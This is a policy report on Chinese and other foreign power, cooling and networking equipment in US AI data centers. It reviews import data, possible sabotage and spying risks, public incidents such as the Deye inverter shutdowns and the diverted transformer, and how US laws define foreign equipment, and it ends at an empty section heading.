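# Export Controls and National-Security Review of Foreign Equipment for US AI Data Centers

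## Foreign equipment in US AI data centers and the laws that apply at each step

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the servers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The servers need steady electricity, cooling and fast links to one another, and US operators buy much of the equipment for this abroad. Some of it comes from China, either as finished goods or as parts inside goods labeled as made in another country. US officials fear that a foreign government could use such equipment to steal data or cut off power, or could stop selling it.

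The Commerce Department, the Energy Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and several other bodies each have power over part of the foreign equipment in US AI data centers, but no single US law covers all of it. Their powers apply at different moments: when a good leaves a country, when it enters the United States, when a new device goes on the market, and when a company buys or invests. Export controls, the best known of these powers, restrict what leaves a country, so US controls do little to restrict a Chinese transformer shipped to Texas. Customs records do not show which imports end up in a data center.

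The available trade figures are therefore rough. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a report from the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group for US producers, puts imports in nine categories of data center equipment at $653 billion in 2025, up from $313 billion in 2020. China's share fell from 41 percent to 11 percent, and Taiwan ($159 billion), Mexico ($142 billion) and Vietnam ($86 billion) overtook it. These totals cover the whole economy, including transformers for suburbs and batteries for cars, so they measure the country's reliance on foreign supply of each kind of equipment, not data center purchases. China's share also varies by type of equipment. It has fallen to single digits in computing equipment, which makes up nearly $580 billion of the total. Power equipment makes up about $77 billion, and most of the batteries in that category are still Chinese.

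### From the high-voltage line to the server hall

Grid power reaches a large campus at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the other coil. The ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages, so a ten-to-one ratio lowers 345 kilovolts to 34.5. Smaller distribution transformers near the buildings then lower the voltage again. Congress has defined these as units that take in no more than 34.5 kilovolts and put out no more than 600 volts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026).

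US factories met 20 percent of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of its demand for distribution transformers, according to *Solving the Gridlock* by RMI, an energy research group. The Congressional Research Service puts the import share for finished distribution transformers lower, at 25 to 30 percent, but that figure rests on one firm's estimate from 2023. Most of the imports come from countries other than China. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) puts Mexico's share at 34 percent of import value between July 2025 and July 2026.

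China's share is harder to determine. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that it fell from about 27 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2025, or $3.6 billion out of $35.4 billion. But the tariff heading used for that figure covers rectifiers, power supplies and other converters as well as transformers. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, reports a Chinese share near 30 percent in certain transformer and switchgear categories. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, whose count the Coalition cites, found that US utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. China's share of a broad, fast-growing category can fall even while the number of Chinese units in one part of it rises.

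Some Chinese transformers may also reach the US through other countries. China's transformer exports to Vietnam rose from $1.5 billion in 2020 to $3.0 billion in 2025, while US transformer imports from Vietnam rose from $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion. The Coalition interprets these parallel increases as a sign of rerouting to avoid tariffs. That is plausible, but the totals would be similar if Vietnam used the Chinese transformers in its own grid and its factories expanded separately.

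Buyers turn to China partly because of long waits for transformers. The Climate Leadership Council puts the average lead time for transformers at two and a half years, and the Coalition reports waits of up to five years for large ones. Crusoe Energy, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants as a stopgap. The Coalition also reports that US utility executives visited a transformer plant in China in January 2026, where about half of the units in production were for the US market.

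Power passes from the transformer through switchgear, which consists of cabinets of breakers, switches and controls that distribute electricity around the site and isolate a circuit when a fault occurs. The United States depends little on China for this equipment. Mexico supplied 40 percent of the $21.7 billion of switchgear that the United States imported in 2025, Canada 9 percent, and Germany and China 6 percent each. The Coalition readily suspects rerouting in other cases, but it considers the Mexican production genuine because China ships very little switchgear to Mexico.

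A UPS, or uninterruptible power supply, sits between the switchgear and the servers. Its rectifier turns alternating current into direct current to keep a battery charged, and its inverter turns direct current back into alternating current. If grid power fails, the battery supplies power for the minutes that backup generators need to start. Lead-acid batteries still meet roughly 90 percent of US demand for UPS batteries, by the Coalition's figures, so lithium-ion UPS systems are less common. Lead-acid batteries also create a dependence on China because they need the metal antimony. China imposed licensing requirements and then a ban on antimony shipments to the United States in 2024 and 2025.

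Many campuses now add much larger batteries outdoors, in shipping containers that hold lithium-ion cells and the electronics that manage them. An operator with such a battery can get a grid connection sooner by promising the utility that it will draw less power at peak hours. The battery also absorbs the sudden swings in demand that AI work produces. Most of these systems use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which are cheaper and less prone to overheating than the main alternative. Chinese factories make more than 98 percent of the world's LFP cells.

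China's position in the power chain is strongest in batteries. It supplied 66.5 percent of US lithium-ion imports in the second quarter of 2026, down from 77 percent a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *US lithium-ion battery imports rebound in Q2 despite trade friction* (2026). South Korea supplied 9.9 percent and Japan 7.1 percent. S&P counts by weight, while the Coalition counts by value and puts China's share at 59 percent for 2025. The lower figure is consistent with S&P's because LFP cells are cheap for their weight. Imports from all countries in the first half of 2026 were 31 percent below the same period of 2025, after new tariffs and sourcing rules took effect. Chinese factories were not short of supply. Global Times' *Chinese companies provide reliable products, solutions to meet rising global demand* (2026), a state newspaper's report of Chinese customs figures, gives a 34.8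 percent rise in battery exports worldwide over the first three quarters. The tariffs have cut US import volume, but Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US battery imports fall to five-year low* still describes US energy storage as heavily dependent on Chinese LFP cells.

For complete battery storage systems, Derentz, Willey and Bazilian's *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (2026) ranks China only third among foreign suppliers in the first half of 2026, behind South Korea and Japan. It adds that systems from allied countries often contain Chinese components. The same is true of systems assembled in the US. By early 2026, US factories could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year but could make only about 20 gigawatt-hours of cells, and roughly two-thirds of the cells used in US installations in 2025 were imported. This may help explain why Rystad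 Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) forecasts that Executive Order 14421, the August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment, will disrupt battery storage more than transformers and switchgear.

Inverters, which connect these batteries to the site's alternating current, raise a similar concern. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) estimates that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of essential grid components, which include inverters, batteries and control systems. Their share of US purchases may well differ from their share of production.

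### Cooling, servers and the links between them

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Chillers, pumps and fans remove it, increasingly with liquid that runs close to the chips. The Coalition groups cooling systems with integrated circuits, networking equipment and cabling in a single $328 billion total, which does not show China's share of cooling.

Servers hold the processors that do the computing. In 2025 the United States imported $253 billion of goods in the customs category that includes servers. Mexico supplied 36 percent, Taiwan 34 percent, Vietnam 14 percent and China 4 percent, down from 51 percent in 2020. The category also covers laptops and desktop computers, so the fall in China's share overstates how much server production has moved, though the direction is clear enough. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn have expanded server assembly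 in Mexico, where they are close to US customers and receive favorable treatment under the North American trade agreement. The United States still imports more than 95 percent of its servers.

Network switches direct data among the servers. Each end of a fiber link has an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. A large AI cluster needs many of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that Chinese companies account for nearly two-thirds of global supply. Another firm, LightCounting, places seven Chinese companies among the world's top ten suppliers. A Chinese transceiver can enter the United States on its own or inside equipment recorded in trade statistics as Mexican or Taiwanese.

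### The Sanxing contract

One recent sale shows how little the public learns about such purchases. 三星电气 (2026), a company based in Ningbo, China, and known in English as Sanxing Medical Electric, announced in a stock exchange filing dated 24 September 2026 that a subsidiary had won a $132 million contract to supply oil-immersed transformers for energy storage at a US data center. The contract equals 6.16 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, according to the filing. The company called the deal a breakthrough for its US power distribution business, which suggests that the units are mid-sized transformers serving batteries rather than the large transformer at the grid connection. It also warned investors that changes in either country's trade policy could affect the contract.

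Sanxing did not name the customer or give specifications, quantities or delivery dates, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Sanxing Hits Limit-Up on Bagging USD132 Million Equipment Deal* (2026). The buyer could be the data center's operator, a contractor or a company that builds battery systems. Suppliers in this trade commonly withhold customers' names. South Korea's LS Electric also did not name the customer when it won a $115 million order for switchgear and distribution transformers at a large US data center, according to the Miami Herald's *SKorea company signs $115M deal for US data center infrastructure*.

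The Sanxing order equals just under 4 percent of 2025 US imports from China in the whole transformer category, which is a lot for one project. Yicai Global also reports larger sales by Yantai Jereh Oilfield Services, a Chinese supplier to the oil and gas industry, which has signed five contracts since November 2025, worth $2.2 billion in total, to supply gas turbine generators to US data centers.

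### One purchase from factory to operator

The maker builds a transformer of this kind to a customer's design. An exporter, which may be the maker or a trading company, declares it to Chinese customs, and a shipping company carries it to a US port. There the importer of record, the company legally responsible for the customs entry, declares it and pays the duty. A contractor installs and tests it, and the operator then takes it over. The company whose AI models run on the site may be a separate party, as OpenAI is in Abilene.

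The importer of record is often a company other than the operator, such as the manufacturer's US subsidiary, a distributor or the contractor. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 90 percent of electric utilities buy their distribution transformers directly from manufacturers, whereas commercial and industrial owners buy through distributors. A data center that buys through a distributor has at least one more company between itself and the factory than a utility that buys directly.

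Different laws apply along the way:

- Export: China's Export Control Law applies when the goods leave China, while the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs, apply to items that leave the United States and to many that later move between foreign countries.
- Customs entry: the Tariff Act of 1930 obliges the importer of record to declare what the goods are, what they are worth and where they come from, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President add tariffs or limits on national-security grounds.
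- Device authorization: under the Communications Act of 1934, many electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone may market them, and new equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get it.
- Transaction: the Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) let it block or set conditions on deals tied to a foreign adversary, and Executive Order 14421 addresses foreign equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning generating stations and the high-voltage grid.
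- Investment: Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 empowers the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to review foreign stakes in US businesses and some land deals.
- Federal purchase: the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs what most federal agencies buy, and Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars them from buying certain Chinese telecommunications and video equipment.

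### Four test items

This section compares these laws using four purchases for a hypothetical campus in Texas. A private US company owns and runs the campus, which takes its power from a 345-kilovolt transmission line.

1. The large transformer. A Chinese company makes it in China and ships it whole. It stands in the campus substation and lowers the voltage from 345 to 34.5 kilovolts for the entire site.
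2. The UPS. A manufacturer outside China builds the cabinet, rectifier and inverter, and fits lithium-ion cells from a Chinese factory. The unit protects one server hall.
3. The servers. A Taiwanese firm assembles them in Mexico around processors of US design. Each arrives with Chinese optical transceivers already in its network ports.
4. The battery container. A US company assembles it in the United States from Chinese cells. The battery management system, which monitors the cells and can disconnect them, runs firmware that the Chinese cell supplier wrote and continues to update.

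## Security risks of foreign equipment and the evidence for them

US officials tend to group the risks of foreign equipment together. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14421, lists sabotage, unauthorized access, malicious remote action and supply disruption in a single clause. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a similar finding by a group of federal agencies that foreign firms could switch inverters off or take data from them, and that the lack of a secure US supply is itself a threat. The order cites no incident, and the passages the FCC quotes describe only what could happen.

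These documents combine four risks: remote shutdown or sabotage, spying, loss of supply or software updates, and hidden defects. Switching off a data center requires access to it, but a government can stop selling transformers without such access.

### What an attacker would need

To shut down equipment remotely, an attacker needs a processor that controls something physical, a communications path to it and a way to give it commands. The commands could come through new firmware (the software built into a device), a stolen password, or a service contract that lets the supplier log in for maintenance. The battery container meets all these conditions because its Chinese cell supplier still updates the firmware. A harmful update could disconnect the cells or relax the limits that keep them from overheating, even if the supplier had hidden nothing in the container. The communications path could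 be a network cable or a radio. In August 2026, federal officials determined that inverters with Ethernet connections pose the same risks as wireless ones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

An attacker would have to target a large transformer's electronics, because its core and coils contain no processor to command. These electronics include monitors that track temperature and check the insulating oil for deterioration. Many units also have an on-load tap changer, a motor-driven switch that keeps the output voltage steady as demand changes by altering how many turns of a coil are in use. An attacker who controlled the tap changer could push the site's voltage too high or too low, until protective relays cut the power. A monitor cannot change the voltage, but false readings could lead an operator to disconnect a healthy transformer. *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*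 (Behr and Vasquez, 2020) cites security specialist Andrew Ginter's warning that attackers could also use a tampered monitor to reach other computers in the substation. Other companies often make these accessories, so the Chinese test transformer might have a US controller, and a Korean transformer might have a Chinese one.

The UPS is a weaker target for a Chinese attacker because a manufacturer outside China built its rectifier and inverter. Battery cells contain no processor, but lithium-ion batteries need management electronics, so the risk depends on whether the Chinese factory supplied bare cells or modules with its own circuit boards and firmware.

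Spying requires access to valuable data and a way to get it out. Power equipment reveals little beyond how much electricity a campus uses, which might hint at when a company is training a large model. A spy would mainly use the equipment as a route to other computers on the site. The servers hold the models and customer data, and the Chinese parts in the test servers are the optical transceivers.

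An attacker can do much less with a transceiver than with a network switch. A switch forwards each packet of data according to its address, runs its own operating system, and lets administrators log in over the network. Whoever controls it can copy selected traffic and send the copy elsewhere. A transceiver serves a single link and normally has no network address of its own. A maker could add circuitry to read or alter the data stream, but that circuitry would have to keep up with hundreds of gigabits per second. The stolen data would still have to leave through the operator's switches and firewalls, and encryption would make much of it useless. Bad firmware could more easily disable the laser and break the link, perhaps in many modules at once.

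The module's fastest processor is also often American. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) reports that Chinese module makers depend on signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell. Even so, *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* (Leong, 2026) reports that officials drafting the ban make the same claims of hardware backdoors, malware and unauthorized remote access about transceivers as about servers and storage. Fusion Worldwide, a parts distributor with a commercial interest in the matter, reports that no confirmed case of data access involving a Chinese transceiver supplier is public.

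Whoever controls a factory or an export license can cut off supply, even of equipment that contains no electronics. All four test items are exposed to this risk, though on different timescales. An installed transformer can run for decades, so a cutoff would mainly hurt new campuses and operators whose transformers fail. In 2019, before the current shortage, E&E News' *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* described the roughly 2,000 US transformers that handle 345 kilovolts or more as very hard to replace.

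Transceivers matter sooner, because every new cluster needs thousands of them. According to Fusion Worldwide, two Chinese companies, InnoLight and Eoptolink, make about 60 percent of the 800-gigabit modules that Nvidia uses. Fusion also cites a Counterpoint estimate that Western suppliers would need 12 to 24 months to absorb the Chinese volume. Another research firm, Cignal AI (2026), is less optimistic and expects Fabrinet, a large contract manufacturer outside China, to need years to replace the leading Chinese makers. It says the main constraint is assembly and testing capacity, since factories outside China make most of the high-end lasers.

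A supplier can also stop providing updates. The battery container would keep working, but nobody else could easily repair flaws in its firmware. US regulators have already faced this problem with inverters. When the FCC barred new foreign models from authorization in July 2026, it waived some of its rules so that makers could keep updating the software of approved models (Martin 2026, *Foreign Inverter Ban*). The waiver lets makers patch installed inverters, but it also leaves open the update channel that a hostile supplier would use.

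Hidden defects can occur without an attacker. A saboteur in a factory could also introduce one, but a physical defect is poorly suited to an attack because the saboteur usually cannot choose when the equipment will fail. Contamination inside a battery cell can cause a short circuit and a fire, and poor insulation can shorten a transformer's life. The cells in the UPS and the battery container are the test items most exposed to hidden defects, because a buyer can test only a sample of them. Deye, a Chinese inverter maker, sold small inverters in Germany without a protective relay that German rules required, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Deye later supplied the relay in an external box.

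Flaws in software are more useful to an attacker. In 2024, Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* described weaknesses in the online platforms that Deye and Solarman, both Chinese companies, used to manage solar equipment. The platforms covered 195 gigawatts of solar power, about a fifth of the world total. The flaws could have let outsiders take over accounts and change inverter settings without any help from the equipment's makers. The companies had fixed the flaws by July 2024, about two months after Bitdefender reported them, according to Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Vulnerabilities in Solarman and Deye Solar Systems* (2024).

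### The public evidence

#### Deye inverters, 2024

In November 2024, some owners of Deye-built inverters in the United States found that the devices had stopped working and showed a message telling them to contact their dealer. Deye told heise online that only a few units displayed the message and that it had not controlled them remotely. It attributed the message to an automatic check of whether each device was authorized for use in the country. Deye does not sell inverters directly in the United States, and its contracts forbid distributors to sell units there without US safety certification. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported instead that the shutdown reached three countries and spared only inverters that were not connected to the internet. Sol-Ark, a US brand whose inverters use Deye hardware and software, said it had no control over Deye's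 actions.

The episode looks like a dispute over sales territory. Nothing public connects it to the Chinese government, and neither account reports any effect on the grid. It is unclear whether someone at Deye sent a command or the devices ran a check installed at the factory. The distinction matters little to the buyer, because either way the maker could still interfere with equipment it had sold. The supplier of the battery container's firmware would have a similar ability.

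#### Undocumented radios, 2025 and 2026

Reuters reported a more serious claim in May 2025. Two unnamed people said US experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. One said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and the internet, but a hidden radio could bypass it. The sources would not name the makers or say how many devices they had found, according to The Watch, a US military magazine that reprinted the story. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo."

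The Energy Department then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Its report, dated 20 January 2026, found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. The department shared the report with parts of the industry but did not publish it. Nichola Groom of Reuters described its contents in February. Two inverters did not match their documents, and the department judged both differences unintentional. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) suggests that such mismatches occur because documents often list only the communication features that the maker has switched on.

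This is the best public evidence on the question, and it counts against widespread tampering. A random sample of 30 inverters would miss every malicious radio only about 4 percent of the time if one in ten inverters had one, but about 74 percent of the time if one in a hundred did. An intelligence service might also alter only the units bound for chosen customers. The laboratories examined inverters, so the claim about batteries has not been tested publicly.

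Concern also subsided in Denmark, where a trade group had found undocumented components in imported energy equipment. The group later ruled out a connection with the US reports and said the equipment was not solar.

#### The diverted transformer, 2019

In 2017 the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity, ordered a transformer from the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng for a substation in Colorado. The 500,000-pound unit reached Houston in August 2019. The agency canceled Jiangsu Huapeng's delivery and installation work and sent the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Behr and Vasquez cite a Wall Street Journal report that suspicion fell on a device that monitored the insulating oil. US companies had made most of the unit's digital controls. Jim Cai, Jiangsu Huapeng's representative, said the company had never had a cybersecurity incident.

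The government did not explain the diversion. When reporters asked about the transformer in 2020, the agency's chief executive called the information confidential because it concerned critical infrastructure, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. The engineer Joe Weiss asserts in Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today* (2021) that the diversion was prompted by the discovery of hardware backdoors that the Chinese had put in an earlier transformer at a US utility. Robert Lee, founder of the security company Dragos, had examined the backdoor story in July 2020 with colleagues at the SANS Institute, a training organization. They gave it a credibility score of zero because the person making the claim had offered no evidence and was in no position to know firsthand.

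The diversion shows that federal officials were worried enough to test a transformer, but the public does not know what they found. US intelligence agencies were still concerned in 2021, when they concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that China's lead in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks," as quoted in Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks*. That conclusion describes a risk and does not report any tampering.

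#### Supermicro server boards, 2018

The best-known spying claim is Bloomberg Businessweek's October 2018 report that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server circuit boards from Supermicro, a California company, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. Both companies denied it. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server, according to HSToday. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies.

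Bloomberg stood by the story and expanded it in February 2021. *The Long Hack*, as quoted by Tsai (2021), reported that US officials had investigated and tried to manage "China's repeated manipulation of Supermicro's products." Supermicro (2021) rejected the new article too, and quoted the National Security Agency as saying it could not confirm the claims. The companies' denials were unusually specific, and no company or agency named in these accounts has publicly confirmed the chips, so the story is poor support for restrictions on servers.

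### The argument for restriction

The case for keeping out Chinese equipment usually depends on four premises:

1. The equipment gives its maker access to a data center or to the grid.
2. The maker's government can compel the maker to use that access.
3. The harm would be large.
4. Lesser safeguards, such as inspecting the equipment or isolating it from the internet, would fail.

This argument applies to sabotage and spying but not to loss of supply, which China's antimony ban has already caused. Chinese laws require companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, but whether those laws apply to a factory in Mexico depends on who owns and controls it. Whether lesser safeguards are adequate depends on what they cost and how well operators apply them.

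A supplier can have remote access to a battery container but not to the coils and core of a transformer in the same shipment. For the UPS and the transceivers, access depends on the details. Hidden radios matter less here than the headlines of 2025 suggested, because makers openly build inverters for remote updates and maintenance. In its report, the Energy Department treats any device that can communicate as a remote-access risk. The think tank FDD (2026), which considers Chinese inverters a clear threat, also stresses the remote access that lets someone adjust voltage and output. A supplier could therefore shut down the battery container even if an inspector found no hidden parts in it.

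The size of the harm depends mostly on how much equipment an attacker can reach at once. The Department of Energy considers one compromised inverter unlikely to affect the wider grid, but thinks coordinated manipulation across many sites could, though it would be harder to carry out. An earlier study of small, scattered power sources, such as rooftop solar panels and batteries, found that an attack on them would have had a negligible effect on grid reliability at the time, according to the department's 2022 summary, *DOE Cybersecurity Report Provides Recommendations to Secure Distributed Clean Energy*. Attacks would begin to affect the whole grid occasionally when such sources equaled about 30 percent of peak demand, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE reports on cybersecurity considerations for distributed energy resources*.

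Experts disagree about how much generating capacity an attacker would need to control to disrupt Europe's grid. Some told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption, while another told the German broadcaster DW that it would take about 10. A European manufacturers' group, whose members compete with Chinese firms, estimates that Chinese inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. By these estimates, an attacker would need to control at most 5 percent of that capacity. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

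An AI campus can be large on this scale. Three campuses the size of the 1.2-gigawatt one in Abilene would draw 3.6 gigawatts. The comparison with inverters is loose, because a campus that disconnects removes demand rather than supply. But either can unbalance a grid, and the Texas grid is much smaller than the European one.

On a single campus, the battery container is the easiest equipment for an attacker to reach, but losing the large transformer would do the most harm. If the battery container shut down, the campus could still run on grid power, though it might have to use less at peak hours. Losing the transformer could stop the whole site until a replacement arrived, possibly years later. To do lasting damage to it, however, an attacker would have to get through its accessories and defeat its protective relays. The harm from batteries becomes large when one supplier can send the same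 bad update to containers at hundreds of sites.

### Ordinary hacking as an alternative

Known intrusions into US infrastructure by Chinese hackers have mostly used software flaws and stolen credentials rather than tampered hardware. Even the official case against foreign routers relies on examples of ordinary hacking. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that when the FCC restricted these routers in March 2026, the supporting determination cited attackers who had exploited router vulnerabilities, including in the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon campaigns. US officials attribute those campaigns to hackers linked to the Chinese state.

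Hackers have good reason to prefer stolen passwords to hardware implants. An implant has to get past factory tests and customer inspections, and its maker could lose foreign customers if it were discovered. A stolen password is cheap, works on equipment from any country and is hard to trace to a government. A ban on Chinese hardware would not prevent its use. In 2020, grid security consultant Patrick Miller dismissed a theory that a Chinese transformer had caused an explosion at a New York substation, telling Vice that attackers had many other ways to do more damage.

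Supporters of restrictions reply that past intrusions are a poor guide to what China would do in a war. A government saving its access for a conflict would leave it unused in peacetime, so an absence of attacks would not show whether China has such access. Mike Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, told Reuters that China sees value in putting some US core infrastructure at risk of disruption. Supporters can also point out that an operator can patch a flaw or change a stolen password, but cannot easily lock out a supplier whose updates it needs. A harmful update from that supplier would arrive through the normal channel with a valid digital signature, so the operator's defenses might accept it.

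This reply is persuasive for the battery container, where the supplier has documented, permanent access. It is much weaker for a transformer without Chinese electronics, which gives the supplier no such access. Secrecy and patience could explain a lack of evidence about any product, so they cannot by themselves show which equipment is dangerous. Facts that an operator can check, such as who writes a device's firmware and what the device connects to, are more useful.

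## What makes equipment foreign: origin, assembly, ownership and control

US regulators classify equipment mainly by where it was made, how much of its content is American, and who owns the supplier. They rarely classify it by who writes its firmware. Each agency has its own definition, so the same battery container can be American under Executive Order 14421 and foreign under the FCC's formula. The projectfinance.law legal newsletter *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* calls the growing number of such definitions a challenge for any foreign business dealing with the United States.

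### Origin and assembly

US customs law generally assigns an import to the country where it was last substantially transformed, meaning that the inputs became a new article with a different name, character or use. A Mexican factory that winds copper wire and stacks steel sheets into a transformer has clearly made something new, but simple assembly often doesn't meet the test. In *Energizer Battery v. United States* (2016), a federal purchasing case that applied the same test, the Court of International Trade held that assembling a flashlight in Vermont from about 50 parts, nearly all of them Chinese, did not substantially transform them. Each part already had its final form and intended use when it arrived.

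Executive Order 14421 has a looser test. The text published by the White House defines "foreign-produced" equipment as an article "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States." The law firm Orrick, in *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026), reads this as equipment manufactured, produced and assembled abroad, so any one of the three steps in the United States would make it domestic. On that reading, the Vermont flashlight would count as domestic. Stoel Rives' alert *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* notes that the definition sets no minimum for domestic content and does not require substantial transformation.

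The FCC's definition for power inverters is stricter. Under the revision that the FCC (2026) announced on 20 August, an inverter is foreign-produced unless it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a "domestic end product," a term from federal purchasing rules. A US factory must make it, and domestic components must account for more than 65 percent of its component cost, or 75 percent for deliveries from 2029.
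- It qualifies for the Section 45X tax credit, which rewards US production of energy components. Congress has closed this credit to products made with "material assistance" from a prohibited foreign entity, so this condition includes a check on who supplied the parts.

The FCC added the tax credit condition in August. The earlier definition referred only to the federal purchasing rule, according to Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*. That rule also makes an exception for commercial off-the-shelf goods, which Morrison Foerster lists as a separate way to qualify. The FCC's August text mentions only the cost threshold, so it is unclear whether an off-the-shelf inverter with mostly foreign parts can still qualify.

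Under this definition, a German inverter is as foreign as a Chinese one, and so is an inverter designed in California but assembled in Mexico. Older entries on the Covered List instead name companies, such as Huawei and ZTE, and extend to their subsidiaries and affiliates wherever their factories are.

### Ownership, control and direction

Executive Order 14421 allows a ban on foreign-produced equipment only if the Energy Secretary finds both a security risk and a link to a Covered Foreign Entity. A foreign country or citizen must also have an interest in the deal, which is true of almost any import. The link to a Covered Foreign Entity can be through the equipment itself or through "any critical component, software, firmware, digital service, maintenance service, or remote-access capability."

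A Covered Foreign Entity can be a country under a US arms embargo, or any person or company that that country's government owns, controls or directs, or that falls under its jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is the broadest of these criteria. It covers a private company in Ningbo with no state shareholders and a German company's subsidiary in Shanghai, because both are subject to Chinese law. The order also covers suppliers that a Covered Foreign Entity owns, controls or directs, including any factory abroad that a private Chinese manufacturer owns.

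The order does not say how large a stake amounts to ownership. The Energy Department faced the same question when Congress used nearly identical words to exclude "foreign entities of concern" from battery subsidies. The department's *Interpretation of Foreign Entity of Concern* (2023) proposed a threshold of 25 percent of a company's voting rights, board seats or equity held by a government. It also counted licenses and contracts that give a foreign entity effective control over production. Under that approach, the overseas subsidiary of a private Chinese company could avoid exclusion if the Chinese state held less than a quarter of it. The department could use the same threshold for grid equipment, but the order's wording permits a wider rule.

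The order takes its list of countries from 22 C.F.R. 126.1, part of the State Department's arms export rules. The list has 24 countries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Trump cites ‘unusual and extraordinary threat’ in executive order*. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* names China, Russia, Iran, Iraq and North Korea among them. A similar 2020 order covered "foreign adversaries," which the Energy Department interpreted as the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The trade publication POWER Magazine reported at the time that the department meant those designations to apply only to that order.

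The longer list changes little for data centers, because few of the listed countries other than China export power equipment. But it makes the rule less predictable, because the State Department can add a country for reasons unrelated to electricity, and grid buyers would have to adjust. Stoel Rives also notes that 126.1 contains both tables of named countries and a broader provision on arms embargoes and sanctions, and that the order does not specify which applies.

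### The four purchases compared

The table applies each definition to all four test items, even those the underlying rule does not cover. For example, the FCC's formula applies only to inverters, and servers are not on the executive order's equipment list. The UPS factory is assumed to be outside both the United States and China.

| Test | Large transformer | UPS | Servers | Battery container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
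| Customs origin | China | Country of the UPS factory | Probably Mexico | None for the container; China for the imported cells |
| Foreign-produced under Executive Order 14421 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign-produced under the FCC's inverter formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
| Maker under Chinese ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chinese critical component or firmware | Yes | Yes, if cells are critical | Yes, if transceivers are critical | Yes |
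| Remote access for a Chinese supplier | Only through added electronics | Unlikely with bare cells | Limited | Yes |

China is on both the arms-embargo list and the 2020 list of adversaries, so the choice between them does not change any answer.

The transformer is Chinese by every measure of origin and ownership, but a Chinese supplier might be unable to access it remotely if a US company supplied its electronics.

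Customs rules and the executive order could treat a UPS differently because of its battery cells. Customs officers would probably treat the finished unit as a new article originating where its rectifier and inverter were built. Under the executive order, Chinese cells could still link the unit to a Covered Foreign Entity, because the order covers critical components. The order does not define "critical," so it is unclear whether cells qualify when a UPS cannot work without them but bare cells cannot receive a command.

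The servers are probably Mexican for customs purposes if the work in Mexico involves more than fitting finished boards into a chassis. Their transceivers, made in a Chinese factory, arrive as part of a Mexican product. If the operator bought the same transceivers separately from that factory, customs would record them as Chinese, although the security risk would be identical.

The two definitions of "foreign-produced" give different results only for the battery container. Under the executive order, assembly in the United States is enough to make it domestic. The FCC's formula instead requires domestic parts to make up 65 percent of component cost. If Chinese cells account for half of that cost, the container's domestic share cannot exceed 50 percent. The container would also be unlikely to qualify for the tax credit, which limits Chinese material assistance.

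### The battery container assembled in the United States

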